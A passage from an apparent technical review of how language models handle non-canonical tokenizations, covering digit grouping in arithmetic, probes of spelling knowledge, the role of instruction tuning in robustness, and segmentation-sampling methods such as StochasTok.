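| Counting letters | 1,001 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 7.0 |
| Acronyms | 3,594 | 49.7 | 57.4 | 7.7 |
| Code description | 4,800 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Ten-digit arithmetic | 1,000 | 36.5 | 70.2 | 33.7 |

For the first three tasks, they split the input into single characters. For arithmetic, they only moved the boundaries between groups of digits.

In the counting task, the model had to count the most frequent letter in a word of five to ten letters. The words came from Llama's own vocabulary, so each is normally a single token. In the acronym task, the model received five random letters, such as "isman", and had to write five words with those initials. One wrong initial made the whole answer wrong. If errors on different letters were independent, accuracy per letter would have risen from about 87% to 89%. In the code task, the model saw a program in one of six languages and had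 to choose which of four descriptions fitted it. The other three described other programs.

The smallest gain, on letter counting, is more than three standard errors. But Zheng and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected gains, so the results don't show how common such gains are. They also report these results for only one model. On CUTE, an existing benchmark about manipulating letters, words and sentences, character-level prompts lowered the same model's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. Separate letters don't help with CUTE's word and sentence questions, which may explain some of the drop.

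### Lining up the digits

Llama 3.1's tokenizer has a token for every group of up to three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. Zheng and colleagues cut them from the right, so the breaks fall where people put commas. One of their problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482. The tokenizer splits the first number into 849, 207, 991 and 3, while cutting from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913.

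| | From the left (canonical) | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849/207/991/3 | 8/492/079/913 |
| Second number | 487/727/848/2 | 4/877/278/482 |
| Sum | 133/693/583/95 | 13/369/358/395 |

With groups from the right, the last tokens are always units, the ones before them thousands, and so on. The model can add them in pairs:

- 913 + 482 = 1,395, so write 395 and carry 1.
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, with nothing to carry.
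- 492 + 877 = 1,369, so write 369 and carry 1.
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

Each token of the sum depends only on the two tokens above it and a carry of 0 or 1.

When digits are grouped from the left, the first tokens of the two numbers start at the ten-millions place, but the first token of the sum starts at the hundred-millions place because the sum has an extra digit. Adding 849 and 487 gives 1,336, which does not fit into one token, so the answer starts with 133 and the 6 moves into the next token. The second pair gives 207 + 727 = 934, or 935 with the carry, so the second token of the answer is 693, which combines the leftover 6 with the first two digits of 935. The later tokens are misaligned in the same way.

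This happens only when the answer has more or fewer digits than the original numbers. If Zheng and colleagues drew their numbers uniformly and made half the problems subtractions, it would affect about 41% of the answers, which is enough to account for a 34-point gain.

Grouping from the right does not solve every problem with carries, because the model writes its answer from the left. To start with 13, it must already have computed that 492 + 877 is more than 999. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models look only one digit ahead for carries, regardless of tokenization, which limits their accuracy when they add several numbers.

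### Earlier and later work on number tokens

Singh and Strouse (2024) introduced the idea of grouping digits from the right in *Tokenization counts*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also group digits in threes from the left. Since OpenAI's service accepts only text, they added commas to force right-to-left grouping. On 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

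Familiarity with commas in large numbers probably doesn't explain the improvement, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, and the model does some computation at every token. To test whether this extra computation helped, Singh and Strouse put separators between groups counted from the left, which adds just as many tokens, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the benefit. In Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic task, extra tokens can't explain the improvement, because a ten-digit number has four tokens whichever end the grouping starts from.

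GPT-3.5's errors also suggest that alignment is the cause. When the sum had more digits than either number, the model was only 8.25% accurate with digits grouped from the left. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit is the first one in the second token, like the 6 in the example above. When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the problem with right-aligned groups before answering, it did almost as well as when the question had commas. Writing only the answer that way helped less.

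Developers have changed how they tokenize numbers several times. GPT-3 used ordinary BPE, which gave some three-digit numbers their own token and split others. Llama 1 and 2 made each digit a separate token, so it makes no difference which end the tokenizer starts from. Llama 3 then switched to groups of three digits, starting from the left. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) describes single digits and these three-digit groups as the two main methods by May 2024.

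Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* compared ways of splitting numbers into tokens by training models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, accuracy was 7% when digits were grouped from the left, 11% when they were grouped from the right, and 26% when each digit was its own token. Single-digit tokens also gave the highest accuracy on longer numbers.

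The best way to split numbers into tokens when training a model isn't necessarily the best for a model already trained with another. Hugging Face changed the tokenization of Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it. Grouping digits from the right raised its average accuracy on addition from 69.9% to 79.1%, while making each digit its own token caused accuracy to fall quickly as the numbers got longer. After a few examples, the model wrote its own answers in right-aligned groups, which it had not learned to do in training.

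Unlike addition, subtraction did not improve significantly. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' result. If half of their problems were subtractions and these did not improve, accuracy on the additions would have had to rise by 67 points. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

### What models know about spelling

Accuracy gains from splitting words into separate letters suggest that canonical tokens make spelling information harder for models to use, but don't show that models lack it. Researchers usually test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's embeddings or hidden states.

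Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) was 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. Some of this accuracy may come from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also helps predict whether it contains a "y". Kaushal and Mahowald found that grammar could explain only part of the result. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, showed that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early language model, each contain enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly.

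The order of the letters is harder to read from an embedding. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested for the letter at each position. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that embeddings contain only part of the information about letters after the first, and later layers reconstruct the rest.

Acharya and colleagues probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When a word appeared in a sentence unrelated to its spelling, the hidden states at the word still contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. A question about the letters added more information in the later layers, at the position where the model answers, and the increase was greater in larger models. The last letter was easier to read at the word than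 at the answer position in Qwen3 0.6B, but the reverse was true in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Small models may therefore contain more information about a word's letters than they use in their answers.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues found a similar gap in letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to give it as their next token. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, probes could decode the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy. The last layers then shifted probability towards a default answer, such as 1.

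The 80% may overstate how much information about letter counts the models encode, because a probe can partly predict a count from clues such as the word's length. Acharya and colleagues found that probes for letter counts outperformed predictions from such clues only on words selected to make the clues useless.

Models can also match pieces of words to whole tokens. Jain and colleagues gave Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, each first with its tokens re-split at random and then in canonical tokens. The model assigned each canonical token a typical probability of about 94% after reading the re-split copy, compared with 8% without it. In a much earlier experiment by Cao and Rimell, however, models had trouble repeating a word whose tokens had changed.

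This helps explain the modest gain in letter counting. Llama already counted correctly in two thirds of cases when each word was one token, so it must have had some access to the spelling or guessed well. When it was shown every letter, it no longer had to recover the spelling, but it still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong. Exact counting doesn't require separate letters either. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could learn how often each letter occurs in each token and add up the numbers. For straw/berry, the count of "r" would be 1 + 2 = 3.

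Tokens hide a word's spelling, which may matter more when a task depends on the position of letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven now fairly old models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On average, they counted a given letter correctly in 77% of words but found the position of its last occurrence in only 32%. Correct counting had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05) and a stronger one with the word's length (−0.21). Accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence fell as the token containing it got longer (−0.23). These correlations compare different words in their canonical tokens, so they can't show how splitting the same word into letters would affect accuracy.

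### Why would code description improve?

It is unclear why splitting text into characters would help with code description, since the spelling of a variable name seldom reveals what a program does. Zheng and colleagues suggest that separate characters give the model more direct access to spelling. But the same model lost more than 20 points with character-level prompts on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which also have four options per question.

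Canonical tokens may hide the structure of the code, because tokenizers often merge brackets, punctuation and line breaks into single tokens. Splitting them gives each symbol its own token. Another possible explanation is that splitting simply made the model more likely to answer with a single letter, as it probably did for Qwen3 4B.

The extra tokens might also help by themselves, because a longer prompt gives the model more computation and more intermediate results to draw on. Zheng and colleagues did not control for this in any of the three character-level tasks. Extra tokens don't help on most benchmarks, but on these tasks the benefit could outweigh the harm. Adding meaningless tokens to the canonical prompt until it is equally long would be a simple control. Splitting only the program, or only the four descriptions, would show which part of the prompt matters.

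### More varied programs

Re-splitting a prompt can sometimes lead to a correct answer even on a benchmark where it lowers the average score. Jain and colleagues studied this with OLMo 2 7B Instruct on HumanEval's programming problems. They compared programs that varied only because the prompt was re-split with the same number of programs sampled at random from the canonical prompt.

To measure variety, they turned each program into a tree of its structure, ignoring names and values, and broke the tree into small parts. The distance between two programs is 1 minus twice the number of shared parts divided by the total number of parts in both programs. If two programs have ten parts each and share four, the distance is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

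Re-split prompts produced more varied programs than random sampling did on most problems. But among correct programs, the variety was about the same, so much of the extra variety probably came from wrong answers. The measure also compares only the finished programs, which is weak evidence about how varied the model's reasoning was.

Random sampling solved more problems than re-splitting the prompt did with the same number of attempts, and it used fewer prompt tokens. Even prompts with deliberate typing errors did better than re-split ones.

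Still, the model solved a few problems with re-split prompts that it did not solve with random sampling. In a follow-up on five problems, Jain and colleagues tried 256 segmentations of each prompt, of which 13, 4, 1, 1 and 1 led to a correct program. The single successes could easily be luck. If random sampling succeeded once in 256 attempts on average, it would have about a 55% chance of finding nothing in the 151 attempts used in the main experiment. At a rate of 13 in 256, that chance would be less than 0.1%.

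They then changed the successful segmentations by applying one BPE merge at a time, keeping each change if the new prompt still led to a correct program. This produced 459 more successful segmentations for three of the problems, two of which had started with only one, so success on at least these problems did not depend on one exact segmentation.

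## Base models and instruction-tuned models compared

Most benchmark results so far come from instruction-tuned models. Base models are trained on the same kind of canonical text, but when Zheng and colleagues gave them character-level prompts to answer, the output was mostly nonsense. They concluded that robustness arises during instruction tuning. Their other tests support the narrower claim that base models can already interpret many re-split words, and that tuning mainly changes what they generate afterwards.

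### Fluency at each stage of training

Zheng and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training in two open families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, so the Llama base model served as its starting point. Each family has four versions:

1. the base model;
2. the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers to instructions;
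3. the model after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers;
4. the final model, after some reinforcement learning.

Every version received the instructions from AlpacaEval, split into single characters. For the base models, the prompt put the instruction after the word "Question" and ended with "Answer". Zheng and colleagues then scored the replies in three ways:

- **Spelling** is the share of words in the reply that belong to the 10,000 most common English words. One-letter words don't count, because some base models repeated a single letter over and over.
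- **Grammaticality** is 1 minus the number of errors per word that an automatic grammar checker finds. A reply with a spelling score below 0.5 gets zero, since the checker finds nothing wrong with some kinds of gibberish.
- **Win rate** is the AlpacaEval score described earlier, in which a judge compares a model's replies to the re-split and canonical prompts.

The base models scored at most 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on grammaticality. The later versions did better on all three measures, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced much of the improvement.

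The garbled replies were sometimes still on topic. One prompt mentioned having guests at home and asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. A base model replied that it was "glade" to hear "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome", so it had clearly recognized the mention of guests at home even though the prompt was split into single letters. In the passage that Zheng and colleagues print from this reply, only nine of the 21 words of two or more letters are common English words. That gives the passage a spelling score of about 0.43, so its grammaticality score would be zero.

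None of the three measures directly shows how much a model understood. A fluent reply can be wrong, and "gauests" counts as a failure although it shows some understanding. The win rate reflects relevance, but it compares each model only with itself, so a model that answers canonical prompts badly can get a good win rate without writing good answers.

### Which part of fine-tuning matters

To find out why fine-tuning helps, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on instructions and answers from the Tülu 3 project. They then repeated the training with one change at a time and tested each model with character-level prompts.

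| Training | What changes | Replies to character-level prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Fluent (spelling 0.786) |
| Loss over the full sequence | The model also learns to predict the instructions | Still fluent |
| Question-answer template | Plain words replace the special markers between turns | Still fluent |
| No template | The answer follows the instruction with nothing in between | Garbled (spelling 0.070) |
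| No instructions | Each answer is cut in two, and the parts become the two turns | Mostly garbled (spelling 0.181) |

Standard fine-tuning trains the model only on its predictions of the answer, while pretraining trains it on every token in the text. This difference can't explain the robustness, because the model stayed robust when fine-tuning also trained it on every token.

The special markers aren't essential either. In an ablation, a model fine-tuned with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also replied fluently. This removes a possible flaw in the comparison of training stages, which used a plain template for the base models and a chat format for the tuned ones.

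The model without a template was trained on the same instructions and answers as the standard model, but with nothing to mark where each instruction ended. It failed, so the content of the training data is not enough on its own to explain the standard model's success.

The last variant tests whether the turn markers are enough by themselves. Zheng and colleagues discarded the instructions and split each answer in two. The first part, as long as the original instruction, became the user's turn, and the model learned to write the rest. At test time, the model received the beginning of an answer in single characters, with the usual turn markers. It had learned to continue the first turn in the second, and its replies were mostly nonsense.

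This variant averaged 0.158 on grammaticality. A reply can score at most 1, and it scores zero if its spelling score is below 0.5, so at least 15.8% of the replies scored 0.5 or higher on spelling. If the grammaticality and spelling averages cover the same replies, the rest averaged at most about 0.12 on spelling. The model seems to have written mostly real words in some replies and almost none in the others, rather than making a moderate number of mistakes in all of them.

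Fluent replies therefore required both a marked boundary between turns and training in which the second turn answers the first. The experiments did not include training on the answers as continuous text, with neither instructions nor markers. That would show how much of the effect comes from further training on this kind of text alone.

Zheng and colleagues ran these experiments with a single random seed, on one dataset and one small model. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.786 to 0.070. But larger models in the same family usually handle re-split prompts better, and they may depend less on the format of their training data.

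### Can base models read the words?

Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 common English words. Both tests required the models to write almost nothing.

In the first test, each model had to repeat a word, such as "revelation", that was split into single characters. The base model did about as well as the tuned one, with 90.8% correct against 92.0%, a difference of six words out of 500.

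The second test gave each model ten solved examples, followed by a pair such as "farme" in canonical tokens and "farmer" in single characters. The task was to identify the misspelled word. The base model was correct 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zheng and colleagues interpret both results as chance performance, but this is less certain for the tuned model. If each word gave one question, its 55.8% accuracy means 279 correct answers out of 500, and random guessing would land that far from 50% in either direction only about 1% of the time. The tuned model may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart.

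Both tests have weaknesses. The first told the model to repeat each word "while correcting any typos", which invited it to treat the input as faulty. A high score therefore shows at most that the model could work out the intended word, not that it treats both segmentations alike. It may not show even that, because a model could copy the ten letters of "revelation" one at a time and produce the same text. Checking the token IDs of the answers would settle this. The experiment by Jain and colleagues described earlier suggests that models can match split words to whole tokens, but that experiment used an instruction-tuned model.

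The model may score near 50% on the second test because it takes both words for misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues believe, because it finds nothing wrong with either, or because it chooses mostly by position without comparing them. A better test would show the model one word at a time, in both segmentations, and ask whether the word is spelled correctly. Having the model compare "farmer" and "farme" with both in canonical tokens would also provide a baseline for the original task.

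### An explanation based on imitation

Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both recognise re-split words but treat them as misspellings. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it writes misspelled text itself. An instruction-tuned model has learned that its reply need not resemble the user's message, so it answers in its normal style.

This explanation fits the ablations well. The model wrote fluently when it had learned to give a separate answer after a clear boundary, but its output degraded badly when it had learned to continue the preceding text or could not identify where that text ended.

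Some evidence also suggests that models imitate the segmentation itself. In preliminary experiments for *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, models wrote more non-canonical tokens as the share of re-split words in the prompt rose. When half the words were re-split, models wrote these tokens 8 to 17 times as often as with an ordinary prompt.

This suggests a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on the base model treating the prompt as misspelled. After a long run of single letters, the model may start writing in single letters or short fragments too. It has had little training in spelling words this way and may lose track of its position in a word. Many of the errors in the canjeero reply fit this explanation. For example, "aam", "hoome" and "keeep" each have an extra letter, although the prompt contained no doubled letters of that kind to imitate. If the garbled replies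 consist mostly of single-letter tokens, that would favour this explanation, while longer tokens would favour imitation of misspellings.

The amount of re-split text may also matter. In the word-repetition test, only the word was split into single characters, whereas the AlpacaEval instructions were re-split entirely. The base model might do well on the first and badly on the second just because much more of the text is re-split. Re-splitting a gradually larger share of the words in a long prompt would show whether the model's writing breaks down at some point.

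In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added realistic typos to benchmark questions in up to 12 languages. They tested nine base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. Tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 40%, for example, the tuned Gemma models' average score on mathematical word problems fell from about 48 to 33. The tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models, partly because they started with higher scores.

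Zhao and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were well written, so their result can be consistent with the finding that tuning makes models robust. It is what one would expect if tuning changes a model's writing style without improving its ability to read damaged text. This evidence is indirect, because a typo changes the letters and re-splitting does not. If the imitation account is right, base models should also write misspelled answers to prompts full of real typos, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how fluent the answers were.

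### Accuracy when the model does not have to write

A multiple-choice test can avoid the problem of garbled output because researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of having it write an answer. Steger and colleagues did this with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples in canonical tokens, followed by a question whose segmentation was drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The answer options were also in canonical tokens.

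The next table compares their results with those of Zheng and colleagues for the instruction-tuned version of the same model with randomly split prompts. COPA questions are about cause and effect, and PIQA questions are about everyday physical tasks. Each question has two options. The "margin kept" columns show retention corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Base: canonical / re-split | Base: margin kept | Tuned: canonical / re-split | Tuned: margin kept |
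|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 78.1 / 71.3 | 87% | 91.3 / 78.7 | 81% |
| COPA | 92.0 / 84.6 | 82% | 97.2 / 87.6 | 80% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.3 / 63.0 | 89% | 77.6 / 66.2 | 80% |
| HellaSwag | 54.8 / 50.2 | 85% | 68.6 / 54.4 | 67% |
| PIQA | 81.4 / 79.5 | 94% | 84.0 / 71.4 | 63% |

The base model kept most of its accuracy on all five benchmarks. It also did well by the same measure on questions outside the table, except on SocialIQA, where its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.1% and it kept only about 62% of its margin over chance.

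These figures are strong evidence that a base model can understand re-split questions. They don't show that it understands them better than the tuned version, even though it kept a larger share of its margin on every benchmark in the table. The base model had ten canonical examples of the task, and it never had to read re-split answer options or produce a reply. The two studies also drew their segmentations by different rules. A fair comparison would give both versions the same prompts and score the same options.

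Base models may learn to handle unfamiliar tokenizations from ordinary pretraining text. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* points out that this text is full of words that take several tokens, such as rare words, names and identifiers in code. A model has to combine these tokens to predict what comes next, and it may then do the same with unfamiliar splits. Researchers have also decoded whole words from the hidden states of base models, although Yang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models for their main tests with character-level prompts.

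### What instruction tuning contributes

Instruction tuning does not guarantee that a model can use a re-split prompt well. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B's replies to character-level AlpacaEval prompts won 38.7% of comparisons with its replies to canonical ones, so the judge often found them as good or better. But on ARC-Easy, as described earlier, the same model lost most of its margin above chance with character-level prompts. The model would therefore seem much more robust if only its fluency were measured than if only its multiple-choice accuracy were.

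Not every kind of fine-tuning helps. Steger and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, the same small model that Zheng and colleagues used for their ablations, on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". When the training text was tokenized canonically, the model reached 94.0% accuracy on canonically tokenized questions but only 64.2% on randomly split ones. Training on varied segmentations reduced this gap. Questions about letters may be unusually sensitive to segmentation, so the gap could be smaller for other subjects.

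Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which was already instruction-tuned, on 1,116 English science questions. Training on ten canonically tokenized copies of each question raised average accuracy across languages from 78.3% to 81.1% for canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 73.6% for randomly split ones. The relative loss from random splitting grew slightly, from 8.5% to 9.4%, so this training did not make the model less sensitive to segmentation.

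The claim that robustness arises in instruction tuning is literally true of only one ability, which is writing a fluent and relevant reply to a prompt split entirely into single characters. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this in English for two model families. The tuning data contained ordinary canonical text, so the models can't have learned this from re-split instructions. They learned to treat the prompt and the reply as separate pieces of writing. The ability to recognise the words must come largely from pretraining, because the base version of Llama could repeat them and answer questions about them well.

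Refusal training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests, appears to carry over to prompts tokenized in unusual ways less reliably than comprehension does.

Tuning might still improve comprehension somewhat. The word-repetition test could hardly detect an improvement, since the base model already scored above 90% and single words are much easier than whole questions. Scoring the same answer options for the same re-split questions at every stage of OLMo 2's training would show whether comprehension improves along with fluency or was already there at the start.

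## Training models on varied segmentations

The first researchers to train models on varied segmentations wanted to improve machine translation. Their systems still received canonical tokenizations when in use, but training on "books" both as one token and as book/s might help a system learn more about how words are built.

In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) sampled a new segmentation of each sentence every time the sentence appeared in training, favouring segmentations to which a unigram tokenizer assigns high probability. This usually raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, by one to two points. The gains were largest for language pairs with little training data.

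Kudo also had the systems translate 64 segmentations of each sentence and keep the translation they rated highest. For Czech to English, this lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 25.8 for the system trained on one segmentation per sentence, but only from 29.6 to 29.2 for the system trained on varied ones. On Japanese scientific papers, however, the same procedure raised BLEU from 26.8 to 27.5 for the system trained on one segmentation.

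BPE-dropout applies the idea to BPE tokenizers by discarding merges at random. Provilkov and colleagues point out that ordinary BPE splits only rare words, so common letter sequences occur mostly inside larger tokens and models rarely see them as separate tokens. Training with BPE-dropout improved translation by up to 2.3 BLEU points, but the benefit shrank as the training data grew. With 16 million pairs of English and French sentences, varying only the English source text raised the score from 34.4 to 34.8, while also varying the French target text lowered it to 33.7.

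### How StochasTok splits tokens

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, applied the idea to language models, with a simpler way of varying the text:

1. Tokenize the text canonically.
2. Pick one token at random.
3. If two tokens from the vocabulary together spell it, put such a pair in its place, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds equal to a fixed proportion of the canonical token count.

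At the usual proportion of 0.1, a text of 500 tokens goes through 50 rounds of splitting. Later rounds can split pieces from earlier ones. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "cats" first becomes cat/s or ca/ts, and a later round may turn cat/s into c/at/s or ca/t/s. The method needs only the vocabulary, so developers can also use it to train an existing model further.

### What small models learned from it

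Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on web text, with and without StochasTok. They then fine-tuned each model on LangGame, a set of multiple-choice questions about the letters in common English words, such as which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. They used canonical tokens to fine-tune every model.

The model trained with StochasTok soon answered almost perfectly, while the one trained on canonical text never reached high accuracy. Since both were given the same canonical questions, the StochasTok model must have learned about spelling from the split tokens and retained this after the splitting stopped. A few thousand further training steps with StochasTok gave the canonical model the same ability. For GPT-2, 7,000 such steps raised accuracy considerably, while the same number of steps on canonical text had no effect.

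BPE-dropout helped less than StochasTok, but the comparison may have been uneven. Both methods used a setting of 0.1, but that setting means something different in each. Steger and colleagues found that BPE-dropout at 0.1 made an average of 0.75 splits in a 15-word example sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer, while StochasTok would attempt about two. The number of splits probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because StochasTok worked well at settings from 0.01 to 0.2.

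In another experiment, Sims and colleagues trained models to add numbers up to 1,000. A model trained only on single digits was almost perfect on questions in that form and almost always wrong on any other. The model trained with StochasTok was almost perfect whether the questions came in canonical tokens, single characters, or segmentations from BPE-dropout or StochasTok. It had already met many numbers in the first three forms, because StochasTok leaves most numbers whole and breaks some into digits, so Sims and colleagues overstate the result when they describe those forms as unseen in training.

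The canonical 50-million-parameter model also failed when it had to continue re-split text. After one heavily split sentence about a scientist and a microscope, it wrote "so a o - d ino". The StochasTok model was more consistent, continuing "The chef sighed and put the" with "dish on the table" for five of six segmentations. Each of its layers brought the hidden states of differently split versions of a word closer together. The canonical model showed no such trend, so training on ordinary text does not automatically produce this ability.

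### The cost on canonical text

Sims and colleagues found no drop in performance on standard language benchmarks at a proportion of 0.1. When Steger and colleagues trained the same kind of small model at a proportion of 0.5, perplexity on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, and accuracy fell by about 2 to 5 points on each of four benchmarks.

Much of the rise in perplexity may come from the training task. At a setting of 0.5, StochasTok splits up to a third of the canonical tokens. A model that has learned this splitting rate will give each whole token only about two thirds of the probability it would otherwise get. That alone could multiply perplexity by 1.5, to about 45, even if the model were equally good at predicting the underlying text.

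### Biased and incomplete sampling

Steger and colleagues identify two flaws in StochasTok. It can't produce some segmentations, such as re/vol/ution, and it favours some of those it can produce. For example, suppose StochasTok applies two rounds of splitting to "cats". The first round gives cat/s or ca/ts, each with probability 1/2. After cat/s, the second round picks "s" half the time, which changes nothing, and otherwise splits "cat" in one of two ways. After ca/ts, it splits either "ca" or "ts".

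| Result after two rounds | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat/s | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c/at/s | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/8 |
| c/a/ts | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ca/t/s | 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 | 3/8 |

The segmentation ca/t/s is three times as likely as c/at/s, simply because two routes lead to it and one of them is wide.

StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K are two proposed alternatives to StochasTok. StochasTok-Uni keeps StochasTok's distribution of how many times each canonical token gets split, but chooses uniformly among all segmentations of the token with that number of splits. Uniform-K fixes the number of splits for the whole text and chooses uniformly among all segmentations with that number, including those whose tokens cross canonical boundaries.

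They compared the rules in the Llama 3.2 1B experiment mentioned earlier, which uses questions about letters from LangGame. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the test questions were segmented uniformly at random instead of into canonical tokens. The columns give the average number of splits per canonical token in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on canonical tokens, the change was −29.8 points.

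| Fine-tuning rule | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

Accuracy on canonical questions stayed between 93.6% and 96.2% under all three rules, compared with 94.0% after canonical fine-tuning, so the models became robust with little or no loss of accuracy. Some models did slightly better on re-split questions than on canonical ones, which is plausible for a task about letters.

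The choice of rule matters mainly in the first column. With 500 test questions, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about one point, so the results at 0.5 are practically the same. The rules differ more in the worst case. On the most damaging segmentation that a search found for each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning but only to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K.

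A follow-up experiment by Steger and colleagues suggests that the improvement they attribute to uniform sampling comes from the wider range of segmentations. They let StochasTok split a token into three pieces at once, so it could reach more segmentations, though its sampling was still biased. Worst-case accuracy improved in the harder tests. Making the sampling uniform without adding segmentations brought no significant gain.

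It is unclear how far this robustness extends beyond the training words. LangGame draws its answer options from the 1,000 most common English words. Each word appears about 40 times on average across the 10,000 training questions, which have four options each, and the fine-tuning used ten random segmentations of every question. The model could have learned many splits of these particular words without learning a general rule. Testing it on words absent from the fine-tuning data would show whether the robustness extends to them.

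Examples in the prompt can improve accuracy on non-canonical tokenizations without any training. Steger and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompts with ten solved questions described earlier. Splitting the solved questions with StochasTok, instead of leaving them canonical, raised accuracy on randomly split LangGame questions from 70.3% to 81.8%. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller, for example from 71.3% to 74.0% on ARC-Easy and from 50.2% to 50.9% on HellaSwag. Ten examples are too few to teach a model how thousands of words are spelled, so they more likely help it use what it has already learned about spelling.

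### English fine-tuning and other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether training on varied segmentations in one language would help in others. As part of this test, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions using LoRA, as mentioned earlier, and measured accuracy on Multi-ARC in their full set of languages. Some versions of the training data contained 10, 20 or 30 copies of each question, either all canonical or with varied segmentations. In their most systematic scheme, every ten copies included one canonical version, one character-level version and eight random ones with length ratios spread between 1 and 3.

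The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column is the relative drop from canonical to random input.

| Training data | Canonical | Random | Character-level | Drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.54% |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 8.97% |
| 10 canonical copies | 81.1 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 9.44% |
| 10 varied copies | 81.1 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 9.13% |
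| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.41% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.64% |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that training on several tokenizations is an effective remedy for sensitivity to segmentation, but their results give this little support. Training on ten identical canonical copies of each question instead of one raised accuracy on all three kinds of input. They attribute this gain to "multiple valid tokenizations", but the model saw only one tokenization of each question.

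A simpler explanation is that ten copies of each question give the model ten times as much training. With the reported batch size and five passes through the data, one copy per question allows at most about 90 updates, at a very low learning rate. This may also explain why the choice of segmentation made almost no difference when each question appeared only once.

A fair comparison uses the same number of copies with and without varied segmentations. At thirty copies, varied segmentations added 1.1 points on random input and 1.3 on character-level input. The advantage is small but probably real, since varied copies did better on random input at every number of copies. One of the varied schemes lost 0.6 points when the number of copies rose from 20 to 30, so differences of that size may be noise.

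Fine-tuning did not make the model less sensitive to random segmentation. The smallest relative drop after fine-tuning was 8.64%, slightly larger than the untuned model's 8.54%. On character-level input, the best scheme reduced the drop only from 16.0% to 15.5%. An improvement of about three points on every kind of input did transfer from English, perhaps because the model had become better at the task or at answering in the required form.

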